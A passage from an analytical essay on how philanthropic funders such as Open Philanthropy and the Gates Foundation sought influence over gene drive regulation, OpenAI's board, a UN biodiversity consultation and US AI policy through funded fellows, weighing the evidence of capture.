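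Open Philanthropy continued to follow the project beyond the scientific work, and in February 2018 it published a notice, *Dr. Stephanie James, Director of Science, and Dr. Karen Tountas* (2018), of a conversation with two FNIH officials that covered their plans for turning the recommendations into policy. Target Malaria welcomed the recommendations as proof that the new questions about gene drives "can be addressed and resolved". That reading was generous, since James and colleagues described the mechanisms for registering the mosquitoes as unclear and left open who would oversee ecological monitoring.

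Greg Lanzaro, a scientist at the University of California, Davis, attended some of the meetings. Good Ventures' *UC Davis — Malaria Gene Drive Feasibility Analysis* (2021) records that in 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $10.2 million over three years for a team he leads to study whether the islands of São Tomé and Príncipe would suit a gene drive test. Open Philanthropy's *UC Davis — Insectary for Malaria Gene Drive Research* lists another $500,000, awarded in 2024, for an insect-rearing facility on Príncipe. One funder has therefore supported the experts who recommended a path to field tests, the leading project that would follow that path, and a study of another possible test site. This is not evidence that the prospect of money affected anyone's advice.

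### A seat on OpenAI's board

In 2017, OpenAI was a two-year-old non-profit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. It had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the grantmaker responded with a larger proposal, which combined a partnership with $10 million a year for three years that OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

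Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly for the partnership, which offered a chance to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues", though it thought general funding for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself. Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week. He planned to argue for research on alignment (keeping AI systems to the goals people intend), serious study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to get to know leading AI researchers and to make safety research more respectable among them.

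Open Philanthropy chose this strategy because it expected the organisations building the most advanced AI to shape what happened, whatever outsiders wanted. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the leaders among them. If AI capable of transforming society arrived within about twenty years, it thought, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy was willing to spend a lot on a relatively small chance of a very large effect, but said that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult".

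Open Philanthropy did not agree with OpenAI about everything. When OpenAI started, it stressed distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks of AI, but might also increase them if some breakthroughs needed protection from misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It still expected some in the future, and saw their different starting points as a reason to work together.

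The last section of the page discloses personal ties between Karnofsky, who was taking a seat on OpenAI's board, and two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Both researchers were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The ties between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI also matter for the decision, because Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers. It cited their views as a large part of its reason for ranking OpenAI so highly, and it consulted its advisers about the grant. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano were among those it asked. If they were, its opinion of OpenAI came partly from OpenAI's own staff. This may have been hard to avoid altogether, since the best-informed advisers in a small field often have a stake in the answer, but Open Philanthropy described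 no step to keep Amodei, Christiano or Karnofsky out of the decision. Readers had no way to judge how much the disclosed conflict mattered.

### Whether the money sped up AI

Critics charge that the grant sped up the development of AI, whose risks worried Open Philanthropy. The charge is plausible on its face, because Open Philanthropy gave general support to an organisation that mostly worked on making AI more capable, and so could not direct the money towards safety alone. Moskovitz replies that OpenAI would have found the money anyway.

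What Open Philanthropy wrote at the time gives that reply some support. It noted that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue and that it was comfortable with the share of OpenAI's funding it was providing, which was not true of all its grantees in the field. The enormous sums OpenAI has raised since are weaker evidence, because investors will give money to a company with a famous product that they might not have given to a young non-profit.

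Even if Moskovitz is right about the money, OpenAI may have benefited from Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the sum made little difference to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI's claim to be working on AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His account of OpenAI's motives is guesswork, but the endorsement could have helped OpenAI even if he was wrong about them. Another donor could have supplied the $30 million, but few could have offered the approval of a major AI safety funder, which might have reassured researchers considering working there.

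Moskovitz's argument also weakens the case for the grant. If OpenAI would have had the money anyway, the money did little good or harm, and the benefit has to come from what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Open Philanthropy had used similar reasoning about gene drives. In its account of the 2016 grant, it was less concerned that the expert group might cause delay because another funder would probably have paid for the group anyway. A year later, its main reservation about supporting Target Malaria was that another funder would likely do so. The reasoning is sound in each case, but a grantmaker that uses it to accept less blame for harm also has to claim less credit for benefits, to the same extent.

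It is hard to establish what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board. He held the seat for a few years and later described the period as a crucial early time for OpenAI's governance. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who seemed to know about the arrangement said that it is difficult to show what any board member changed, and that there might be legal limits on what people could disclose. The discussion also includes a less transactional account of how the seat came about, in which OpenAI's Sam Altman was happy to have Open Philanthropy involved but wasn't selling a seat for money, and young organisations often give seats to major backers.

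Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did, or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. This was a good test, but an outsider applying it would need to know which decisions Karnofsky opposed, which ones changed as a result and what the other directors would have done without him. Board discussions are normally private, so influence bought through a board seat is hard for outsiders to assess.

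### Influence over a developer and influence over its regulators

The OpenAI grant gave the funder far more control over the recipient than the Target Malaria grant did. At OpenAI the funder gained a vote and regular access to decision-makers, while at Target Malaria it asked for updates twice a year and supported plans that the project had largely drawn up itself. But the malaria grant had more to do with government, because it paid for contact between a developer and the officials who would rule on its applications.

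Each arrangement creates a different danger. Courses run by an applicant could lead regulators to see a technology as its developers do, even if nobody intends to mislead them. A board seat was meant to influence the developer, but it could also influence the funder. Once Open Philanthropy's executive director shared responsibility for OpenAI, criticism of OpenAI became partly criticism of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main donors also later held a stake in Anthropic, the company that Dario Amodei went on to lead.

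Open Philanthropy published informative pages on both grants. The Target Malaria page lists planned activities in detail, including the consultant's extra days, and the OpenAI page discloses facts about people's homes and engagements that many organisations would have left out. But staff at the recipients read both pages before publication, and the pages announced decisions that Open Philanthropy had already made. Outsiders could object afterwards, but a villager in Burkina Faso or a rival AI safety group had no part in the decisions, and a private grantmaker has no legal duty to give them one.

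Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant did not secure lasting independent oversight of OpenAI. A grant brings no shares, and the funder had no formal power there once Karnofsky left the board. The non-profit has since become the OpenAI Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business, a stake worth roughly $130 billion on paper, and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring in October 2025. The 2017 grant equals about one part in 4,000 of that valuation. According to Inside Philanthropy (2026), most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it is meant to hold to its mission.

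### Target Malaria after Burkina Faso

Target Malaria made more visible progress during its grant. On 1 July 2019 it released genetically modified mosquitoes in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso, the first such release in Africa. The males were sterile and carried no gene drive. The national authorities had authorised the release and the community had agreed to it, according to *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*, an account by the project's local field team.

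The next step was a strain of males that produce mostly sons, again without a gene drive. In July 2025 the project obtained permission from Burkina Faso's biosafety agency, its environmental assessment agency and a health research ethics committee, according to ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito*. On 11 August the team released males in the village of Souroukoudingan, about 16,000 of them according to Kupferschmidt (2025), *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*. A week later the authorities told the project to suspend all its activities, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that those activities had ended permanently.

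GeneConvene's *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* reports that officials sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes, ordered the team to destroy its samples and had the released males killed with insecticide. Jonathan Kayondo, who leads Target Malaria's work in Uganda, said the Burkinabe scientists had gone through all the regulatory approvals and "were not operating illegally". He had a professional interest in defending them, but the permissions support his account. The closure also deprived his team of data it had hoped to build on, and threatened to raise its costs and disrupt its plans.

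Open Philanthropy had expected regulatory staff, courses and better evidence to improve the chances of approval and acceptance. Burkina Faso's regulators approved the release, but the government then overrode them, which suggests that persuading the responsible agencies is a poor substitute for political support. The approvals do not show how much the courses or extra staff helped, since the regulators might have granted them without either.

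In its statement on the suspension, Target Malaria said it received core funding from the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, although the term of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had ended in April 2021. The project's 2023 fact sheet lists no further money from Open Philanthropy, so a second large grant seems unlikely. Readers of the statement would still have thought the project had two current American backers, which was awkward while activists were attacking it as a Western scheme.

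As of late 2026, all of Target Malaria's gene drive research remains in contained laboratories. UA.News reports that the Uganda Virus Research Institute imported a strain that produces mostly male offspring, with the approval of two national bodies, and is now studying it. No releases are planned in Uganda, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that the project is studying local mosquitoes and environments in Ghana and talking to communities and policymakers. In December 2025 the research team published results for a drive that produces far more males than females and eliminated caged populations without generating resistance.

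Public bodies have also begun to do some of the work that Open Philanthropy paid Target Malaria to do. In May 2026, the WHO, the African Union's development agency and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development held a workshop in Accra on regulating genetic methods of pest control, attended by about 50 experts from 15 African countries, UA.News reports. Think Global Health argues for a wider separation of roles, in which developers would supply mosquitoes and safety data but would not also be the technology's main sponsors, its public advocates and the judges of whether it is ready. By that standard, the 2017 grant gave Target Malaria too many roles.

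It is too early to know how long the closure will delay the project. A delay of more than 15 days would exceed the time that Open Philanthropy needed its grants to save to match bed nets. The delay counts against the grants only if foreign funding helped to provoke the closure. The government's stated reasons are too general to show whether it did, though its appeal to scientific sovereignty makes it a fair question.

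## The Gene Drive Files and the coordination of experts at a UN convention

Gene drive research drew suspicion over its foreign donors long before Burkina Faso shut down Target Malaria's work there. In December 2017 campaigners published more than 1,200 emails and other records, which they called the Gene Drive Files. Many of the emails concerned the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity. A public relations firm using Gates Foundation money had organised scientists to take part in one of the treaty's consultations while campaign groups were asking governments for a moratorium on gene drives. Public accounts of lobbying usually cover only what people said in the open, but these emails also include the planning, so this is one of the better cases for judging how a funder can influence rules.

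### The call for a moratorium

On 5 December 2016, during a CBD conference in Cancún, Mexico, 170 organisations asked governments for a moratorium on the development, experimental use and release of gene drives, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying. Thirty environmental leaders, including the primatologist Jane Goodall, signed a separate letter opposing proposals to use the technology, especially in conservation.

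Some governments liked the idea of a moratorium, but the final agreement only urged caution in field tests and supported better risk assessment, according to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*. Andrea Crisanti, who works on gene drives against malaria at Imperial College London, told the magazine he was "very relieved". He and others had feared that a moratorium would scare away funders and prevent field tests. He expected the opponents to be "more organized next time".

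The same conference continued an expert group on synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms with new genetic traits), the heading under which the CBD discusses gene drives. But it dissolved another group that campaigners had expected to write risk assessment guidelines. The campaign site GMWatch called the dissolution a step backwards.

### How the CBD took advice

From July to September 2017 the CBD ran an online forum on synthetic biology, which anyone could apply to join. The Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology would then meet in Montreal in December, draw on the forum's discussions and make recommendations. Governments would decide what to do at their next conference, in Egypt in November 2018.

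The forum and the expert group could affect which arguments and evidence reached the governments that would decide on a moratorium, but could not impose one or rule one out themselves.

### The recruitment of scientists

The firm was Emerging Ag, a small Canadian company whose founder, Robynne Anderson, had been a communications director at CropLife International, the lobby group for the pesticide and biotech seed industries. Stephanie James of FNIH first put the scientists in touch with it. FNIH was then running the expert group on field tests that Open Philanthropy paid for. According to FNIH's *Gene Drive Research Forum*, FNIH, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, held a meeting in Washington on 22 March 2017 on how funders of gene drive research might cooperate. Six days later, James emailed several scientists to introduce Isabelle Coche of Emerging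 Ag.

*Gates Foundation hired PR firm to manipulate UN over gene drives* (Latham, 2017) quotes the email at length. James wrote that Coche wanted scientists who could cope with the kinds of conversation that arise at the CBD, and that Coche would explain what it would take to "fight back against gene drive moratorium proponents" before the 2018 conference. James added, "We are going to have to take the fight outside the laboratory."

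Other organisations also recruited scientists for the forum. In May 2017 Heath Packard of Island Conservation, an American charity interested in using gene drives against invasive rodents, urged scientists to get themselves or a colleague nominated. He wanted them to balance discussions that might otherwise lean towards a moratorium.

Ben Robinson, who worked with Coche, told the scientists he would monitor the forum, send regular summaries and highlight "topics and posts you may wish to address". If they lacked the expertise to answer a point, he would help find someone in the group who had it. Latham describes these messages as instructions, but the one he quotes reads more like an offer of help, which a busy scientist could ignore. Such help would still have made it much easier to reply quickly to a critic.

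Friends of the Earth counted more than 65 experts whom the firm had recruited and coordinated, including a senior Gates Foundation official, a DARPA official, and scientists from governments and universities. The count does not show how many of them posted in the forum, or how many of their posts followed a suggestion from the firm.

Latham names three people in the network who also sat on the official expert group: Todd Kuiken, a researcher at North Carolina State University; Paul Freemont, a professor at Imperial College London; and Robert Friedman, who worked at the J. Craig Venter Institute. According to Cohen (2017), whose report includes replies from both sides, Emerging Ag was working with Kuiken and other members of the group to help recruit scientists for the forum. The Gates Foundation also took part through Jeff Chertack, a policy officer who sat on the network's coordination team.

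### What the $1.6 million paid for

The foundation gave Emerging Ag $1.6 million to increase "awareness, understanding, and acceptance" of possible gene drive uses for the public good. The three-year programme included managing the scientists' network, setting up a website and organising meetings, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Scientists fight back against call for moratorium on gene-drive research* (2017).

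The dates cast doubt on campaigners' claim that the money paid for the "fight back". Coche told Cohen that the firm did not receive the contract until August 2017 and had begun recruiting scientists long before then for Target Malaria, its client for four years. James wrote her email about five months before the contract.

Coche had an interest in correcting the story, and her correction changes less than it might seem to because Target Malaria got most of its money from the Gates Foundation. The foundation therefore probably paid for most of the earlier recruitment too, but less directly. Neither Latham nor Friends of the Earth mentions Open Philanthropy, whose grant to Target Malaria had begun that May.

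### The release and the critics' case

Edward Hammond, a biosafety activist from Texas, had resigned from the expert group. Working with Third World Network, a campaign group, he used North Carolina's public records law to ask North Carolina State University for the correspondence of Kuiken and two colleagues. The university released it on 27 October 2017. Hammond's allies published it on 4 December, the day before the expert group met in Montreal, along with records from Texas A&M University and records that the ETC Group had obtained from the Canadian government.

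The files contain only one side's planning, because public records laws apply to state universities and government departments but not to Friends of the Earth or the ETC Group.

Friends of the Earth accused Emerging Ag of trying to "stack" the UN's advisory process and to "flood" the forum with coordinated contributions. It said some scientists had joined without disclosing their conflicts of interest or the role of paid consultants in their posts. Corporate Europe Observatory said the three members of the expert group had undeclared financial interests in gene drives through their employers. Friends of the Earth added that two of those employers had together received over $100 million from the US military and other funders for gene drive work.

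Readers of advice from Kuiken, Friedman or Freemont would reasonably want to know about that total, though it covers whole institutions and does not show that any of the three gained personally. Hammond made a simpler and in some ways better complaint about the process. He told Cohen that having a "back office" assess every post and suggest who should reply, and what they should say, was "not the way this process works".

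Nina Holland of Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that campaign groups organise too, but said they "never have these kinds of resources". Her claim is plausible, but neither her group's article on the files nor the Friends of the Earth release discloses who funds each group's campaigning, so readers cannot compare the two sides' budgets. VICE pointed out that Third World Network had endorsed the moratorium in 2016 and was not a neutral source. Holland also admitted that a project meant to relieve human suffering is "not at all an easy thing to oppose".

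### The scientists' defence

Kuiken told Cohen that the allegation of covert influence was "complete bullshit". He had invited researchers he knew to join the forum and saw nothing wrong with it, since anyone could apply and "there's no way to covertly influence an open online forum". Friedman said opponents sometimes made "pretty fishy" claims on the forum, which experts ought to answer. He also asked how 170 organisations had come to sign the same call for a moratorium if nobody had coordinated them. Coche said that many gene drive researchers had never been in touch with one another and some had not known what the CBD was.

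An editorial in the journal Nature, which The Guardian Nigeria adapted and reprinted as *Gene-drive technology needs thorough scrutiny*, sided with the scientists. It called the release an "unfair attempt to create damaging and polarizing spin" and the emails "mostly mundane", and expressed concern that the campaign would discredit scientists' role in the UN talks. It also compared the release to the 2009 theft of climate scientists' emails. VICE argued that this was a poor comparison because Hammond had used a lawful request. Nature's press manager denied that the editorial had equated the two. VICE also criticized Hammond, whose website called gene drives "genetic extinction technology".

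Kuiken's reply is a good answer to the charge of packing a closed discussion, since the forum was open and anyone could read its posts. But it does not address the complaint about disclosure, because a delegate reading a post could not tell that a public relations firm had suggested the topic.

On the other hand, no one has produced an email in which a scientist agreed to write something they did not believe. Kuiken supported research on gene drives but not necessarily their use, a distinction Cohen's article had to clarify after publication. Without evidence that money changed what people thought or were willing to say, the files do not establish epistemic capture.

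Coordination can still make a consultation less informative when everyone in it is sincere. If n people give opinions that are equally uncertain, and any two opinions have a correlation of r, their average is worth as much as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. Suppose r is only 0.1. Then 65 coordinated experts are worth 65 ÷ 7.4, or about nine independent ones. Friedman's point about the campaigners survives the same test, because 170 organisations with the same correlation are worth between nine and ten. The value of r here is invented, and a contributor who brings a new fact is worth more than the formula allows. But a delegate who counted either group at face value would have been badly misled about how many separate judgements lay behind it.

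### The sponsors' guiding principles

On 1 December 2017, three days before the release, the journal Science published a set of principles for the sponsors and supporters of gene drive research. The signatories undertook to:

- advance good science for the public good
- promote stewardship, safety and good governance
- be transparent and accountable
- engage thoughtfully with affected communities, stakeholders and publics
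- strengthen capacity and education.

In a 2018 letter in GeneWatch, Christophe Boëte, a research scientist in Montpellier, wrote that thirteen organisations had made the commitment, including the Gates Foundation and FNIH. He accused those two of breaking the third principle by promising openness in public while lobbying UN agencies "behind closed doors". He also noted that nobody could hold the signatories to account, because the principles were voluntary and had no legal force.

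The timing makes it hard to call this a breach of the principles. James wrote her email eight months before they were published, and the forum had closed by the time they appeared. Target Malaria, for which Emerging Ag was doing the early recruitment, had not signed them. But James co-wrote the principles with three others, so she almost certainly knew what openness would require. The fairer criticism is that FNIH and the foundation did not disclose the coordination when they made their promise, and it came out only through a records request.

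Boëte went further and suggested that some members of FNIH's expert group on field tests might have been part of FNIH's lobbying or under its influence. He offered no evidence, and said the problem might be one of appearance. The group's demands for outside review before each stage of testing make it look less like a lobbying exercise. Still, it drew suspicion because it shared an organiser with the campaign at the CBD.

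On 7 December, three days after the files were released, FNIH and the Wellcome Trust held a meeting in London to start putting the principles into practice. The Gates Foundation kept paying Emerging Ag. The foundation's *Emerging Ag Inc* (2020) lists a grant of $2,551,154 over 36 months, and MESA's *Supporting an Enabling Policy Environment for Gene Drive Research* lists a further $2.17 million for June 2023 to May 2026. Including the first contract, the total is about $6.3 million over almost nine years.

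The stated purpose of both later grants is to increase "awareness and understanding" of gene drive applications in international policy forums. Their descriptions omit the word "acceptance", which appeared in the 2017 description. This may be only a change in wording, but anyone can now look up that the foundation pays this firm to work on policy forums. A listing does not identify which scientists the firm briefs, so it would not have addressed Hammond's complaint.

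### New rules on conflicts of interest

Campaigners wrote to the head of the CBD on 4 December 2017 to ask for rules on conflicts of interest. According to IP-Watch (2018), governments adopted such rules in November 2018, the treaty's first decision on conflicts of interest in expert groups. The decision does not mention gene drives or Emerging Ag. The files may not have been its only cause, but they gave campaigners a vivid example while governments were working on it.

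Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts of interest*, before selection every nominee to a technical expert group must complete a form on the financial interests of the nominee, their employer and the nominating organisation. The convention's staff review the forms, and the bureau, a small steering committee of government representatives, approves the members. The bureau may appoint someone with a conflict if the group would otherwise lack the necessary expertise. In that case, members' interests must balance one another, the public must be able to learn of the conflict on request, and the expert must promise to be objective or withdraw.

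The procedure distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias, meaning a strongly held view from which the expert does not stand to gain. Working for a public research body is not in itself a conflict under the procedure. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Conflict of interest policy and caution on gene drives at UN biodiversity* describes this as an exemption that Argentina won. Nominees must still state their employer, however. Anyone may ask for a completed form, without contact details or any private information that the staff agree to remove, so the article is mistaken in saying that declarations remain confidential.

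These rules would have covered part of what happened in 2017. Kuiken, Friedman and Freemont would have had to answer a question about their employers' financial interests in gene drives. They might also have had to mention their work with Emerging Ag in response to a broad question about professional and other activities. But the 65 or more experts would have had no new duties as participants in the online forum, because the procedure covers only formal expert groups. Third World Network asked governments to extend it to online forums, but they did not.

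The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report on the implementation of the procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts* (2024) describes cases in which the procedure was used. In two cases, staff judged that nominees had potential conflicts, and the nominees did not join the group. In a third, some members of an advisory group withdrew from particular discussions.

In the fourth case, a civil society organisation complained about a member of the risk assessment group and, on request, obtained a form that declared no conflict of interest. But the body that nominated him managed a research project relevant to the group's work, as its nomination letter made clear. Several organisations then objected, and the group's chair negotiated an arrangement with them and the expert. Disclosure on request therefore worked, but only because outsiders asked. The CBD's staff conceded that they have no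 established way to check whether a form is complete or accurate, and that some nominations arrived without one.

They proposed modest changes, such as adding the nominee's job title and a promise to withdraw from discussions where a conflict of interest exists, and briefing each new group. In November 2024, the parties to the Cartagena Protocol adopted a further decision on the procedure.

### The moratorium debate since 2018

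At the 2018 conference in Egypt, governments again declined to adopt a moratorium. They agreed that countries should assess gene drive projects case by case and seek the consent of indigenous and local peoples. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) described this as a rejection of anything like a moratorium, while Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* reported that the UN had "put the brakes on". The ETC Group, which had wanted a formal ban, called the decision "pretty strong and significant". Both sides could claim some success, as is common with texts that nearly 200 governments have to accept.

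At the 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, governments welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of organisms with engineered gene drives. Target Malaria praised the guidance as science-based. Third World Network instead highlighted an expert group that had examined gene drives and four other subjects and recommended deeper assessments. The debate had shifted from whether to halt the technology to how closely governments should examine it.

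Opponents came closer to a moratorium at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and private groups. In October 2025 the members rejected a "precautionary pause" on genetic engineering in the wild by one vote, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*. They then backed case-by-case evaluation with 88% of the vote.

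CBD negotiators met in Nairobi in July and August 2026 to work on an action plan for synthetic biology. Third World Network reported that the draft remained "heavily bracketed", meaning governments had not agreed on much of the text, and blamed commercial and vested interests for unproven claims of benefits. Target Malaria followed the talks openly. O'Loughlin, a geneticist who also works on its relations with outside groups, wrote about them on its website in *CBD SBSTTA-28*.

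The decision fell to the conference in Yerevan, Armenia, which ended on 31 October 2026 with nearly 50 decisions. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports one on synthetic biology and one on assessing the risks of modified organisms. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports the same two and mentions no moratorium on gene drives. Governments meet next in Ecuador in 2028.

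### Whether the coordination changed an outcome

The coordination probably didn't change the outcome that the campaigners cared about most. Governments rejected a moratorium in Cancún, before James wrote her email, and again two years later in Egypt. The CBD works by consensus, so a handful of determined governments can block a moratorium. Canada, Brazil and Colombia fought even the language on consent at the Egypt meeting, and it is hard to imagine them accepting a ban if the forum had gone the other way.

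VICE found no proof that Emerging Ag had swayed the official discussions. The release of the files also makes the comparison unreliable, because the expert group met a day later, when the story was in the news. AlterNet (2017) reported that UN diplomats expected the story to worsen the "bad name" that gene drives already had with some countries. The exposure may therefore have hurt the developers that winter, even if the firm's work had helped them in the autumn.

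A consultation might also change the details of an outcome, softening a recommendation or removing a proposed test without anyone noticing. To show this, a researcher would have to trace points from Emerging Ag's messages into the forum, then into the expert group's report and the governments' text, and establish that they would not have appeared there otherwise. The campaigners' accounts cover only the first step, from the messages to the forum.

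The strongest insider claim of influence comes from a different lobby, the Public Research and Regulation Initiative. Piet van der Meer, a former Dutch official, founded it in 2004, and its past funders include Monsanto and CropLife International. He offered round-the-clock help to "like-minded" government and industry experts during UN talks, and wrote that the group's members had had "quite an impact" on the CBD's conferences and expert groups. Lobbyists have an incentive to claim influence, but helping delegates during a negotiation is a more direct way to affect the text than posting on a public forum, and such help was available well before the Gates Foundation's contract.

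Donors may have helped to bring about one change, the sharp move by many African governments in favour of gene drives in 2018. Thirty-seven African organisations accused these governments of repeating the position of corporations and "private foundations". Open Philanthropy was paying for Target Malaria's courses for African regulators, and FNIH was working with an African Union agency on workshops about gene drive communication. But the governments also had most of the world's malaria deaths to deal with, which is reason enough to want a new way to control mosquitoes. The accusation came from opponents, and the emails do not settle it, because the records requests went to American universities and the Canadian government rather than the African ministries that changed their minds.

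The emails show that organising experts was cheap. The first contract cost just over $500,000 a year, about a twentieth of what the foundation was then giving Target Malaria to develop the mosquitoes. Nobody has shown that the CBD's members decided differently as a result, so the case falls short of regulatory capture.

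## Donor-funded fellows and think tanks in US AI policy

Emerging Ag helped scientists address a UN process from outside. In Washington, philanthropic money for AI policy also pays the salaries of people who work in congressional offices and federal agencies. The best-known programme is the Horizon Fellowship, which began as an Open Philanthropy project in 2022. Open Philanthropy has also given millions of dollars to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, for its president to spend as he sees fit. Critics and defenders agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the donor gets influence over the law in return.

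### How the fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, recruits people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies and places them in government offices and think tanks, mostly for one or two years. Horizon selects the fellows. For the 2027 group, it is using written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Successful applicants take a part-time course on how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers. They then decide which hosts to approach, Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice, and the hosts decide whom to take. Horizon pays the fellows' salaries, while the hosts direct and supervise their work.

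Under these rules, neither Horizon nor its donors can assign a fellow to a particular senator. But an office that wants one of these free experts can choose only from the people Horizon has picked and trained, so Horizon's influence on policy, if it has any, probably comes mainly from its choice of fellows.

Fellows in Horizon's 2027 group will earn $130,000 a year, junior fellows $78,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained at the time that he did not want to attract people who would later refuse a government salary (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). That reasoning fits poorly with a scheme Horizon advertised in July 2026, which offers senior people $250,000 or more to work on AI security in the executive branch (Ogar,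 *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, 2026). However, the newer scheme is for people with relevant experience rather than people trying out a new career.

Horizon has more than 100 current and former fellows. It has placed fellows in the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on competition with China, and think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment. By Horizon's own count, over 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, so a donor's money can have effects long after it stops paying their salaries.

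The legal basis for the outside salaries is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the investigation that made Horizon widely known. Congressional ethics rules also bar fellows from doing the work of a regular employee and host offices from contributing to their pay, according to *How to host a fellow*, a guide from TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists in Congress. An office that worries about depending on an outside donor therefore cannot reduce the dependence by sharing the cost.

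### Where Horizon's money comes from

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Zwetsloot ran the programme as a consultant until Horizon could operate as a separate organisation. When Politico asked him in 2023 what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy, he did not answer. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since the first $3 million.

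Horizon's tax filing for 2022, which Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reproduces, largely answers the question for that year. Horizon received $11,937,990. US charities like Horizon must also report how much came from large private donors, counting only the part of each donor's gifts that exceeds 2% of the charity's total support. Horizon's 2% line was $238,760, and it reported an excess of $11,599,230. If two donors had crossed the line, they would have given at least

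$11,599,230 + 2 × $238,760 = $12,076,750,

which is more than Horizon received from everyone. So there was only one such donor, and it gave

$11,599,230 + $238,760 = $11,837,990,

or 99% of the total. All the others together gave $100,000.

The public copy of the filing omits the donor's name, but the amount matches a single $11.8 million grant from Good Ventures listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Grantable and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* both date the grant to 2023. Horizon's total income that year was only $4.4 million, so the money almost certainly arrived in 2022.

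Horizon has since found other donors. Grantable counts $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, including 39% from Good Ventures. The next two largest funders, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, together gave $14 million. Both manage accounts for individual donors, whose names need not appear in the public record. Nearly half the money therefore has no identifiable source, and outsiders cannot tell how much Horizon has reduced its reliance on its first donor.

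Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to get a particular policy adopted. Horizon's savings may protect it from donor pressure better than that rule does, because it could afford to lose a donor. At the end of 2024 it held $20 million, enough for almost four years at that year's spending of $5.2 million.

### Politico's investigation

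In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was preparing AI legislation with senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum that September.

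Critics told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network was drawing Washington's attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and towards catastrophes that might never happen. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote a White House blueprint for an AI bill of rights, feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest. If he was right, whoever chose the topic Congress dealt with would have had great influence. This is a charge of agenda capture, applied to lawmakers rather than researchers.

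Politico documented the money and the placements well. Its evidence that they changed what Congress cared about is much thinner. It offered no measure of what lawmakers had discussed before the fellows arrived, and Congress was hearing the same message from elsewhere. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged it to require licences, and in May 2023 people at several leading AI companies had signed a letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". (The group that organised the letter, the Center for AI Safety, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, so even this source was not fully separate from the donor.)

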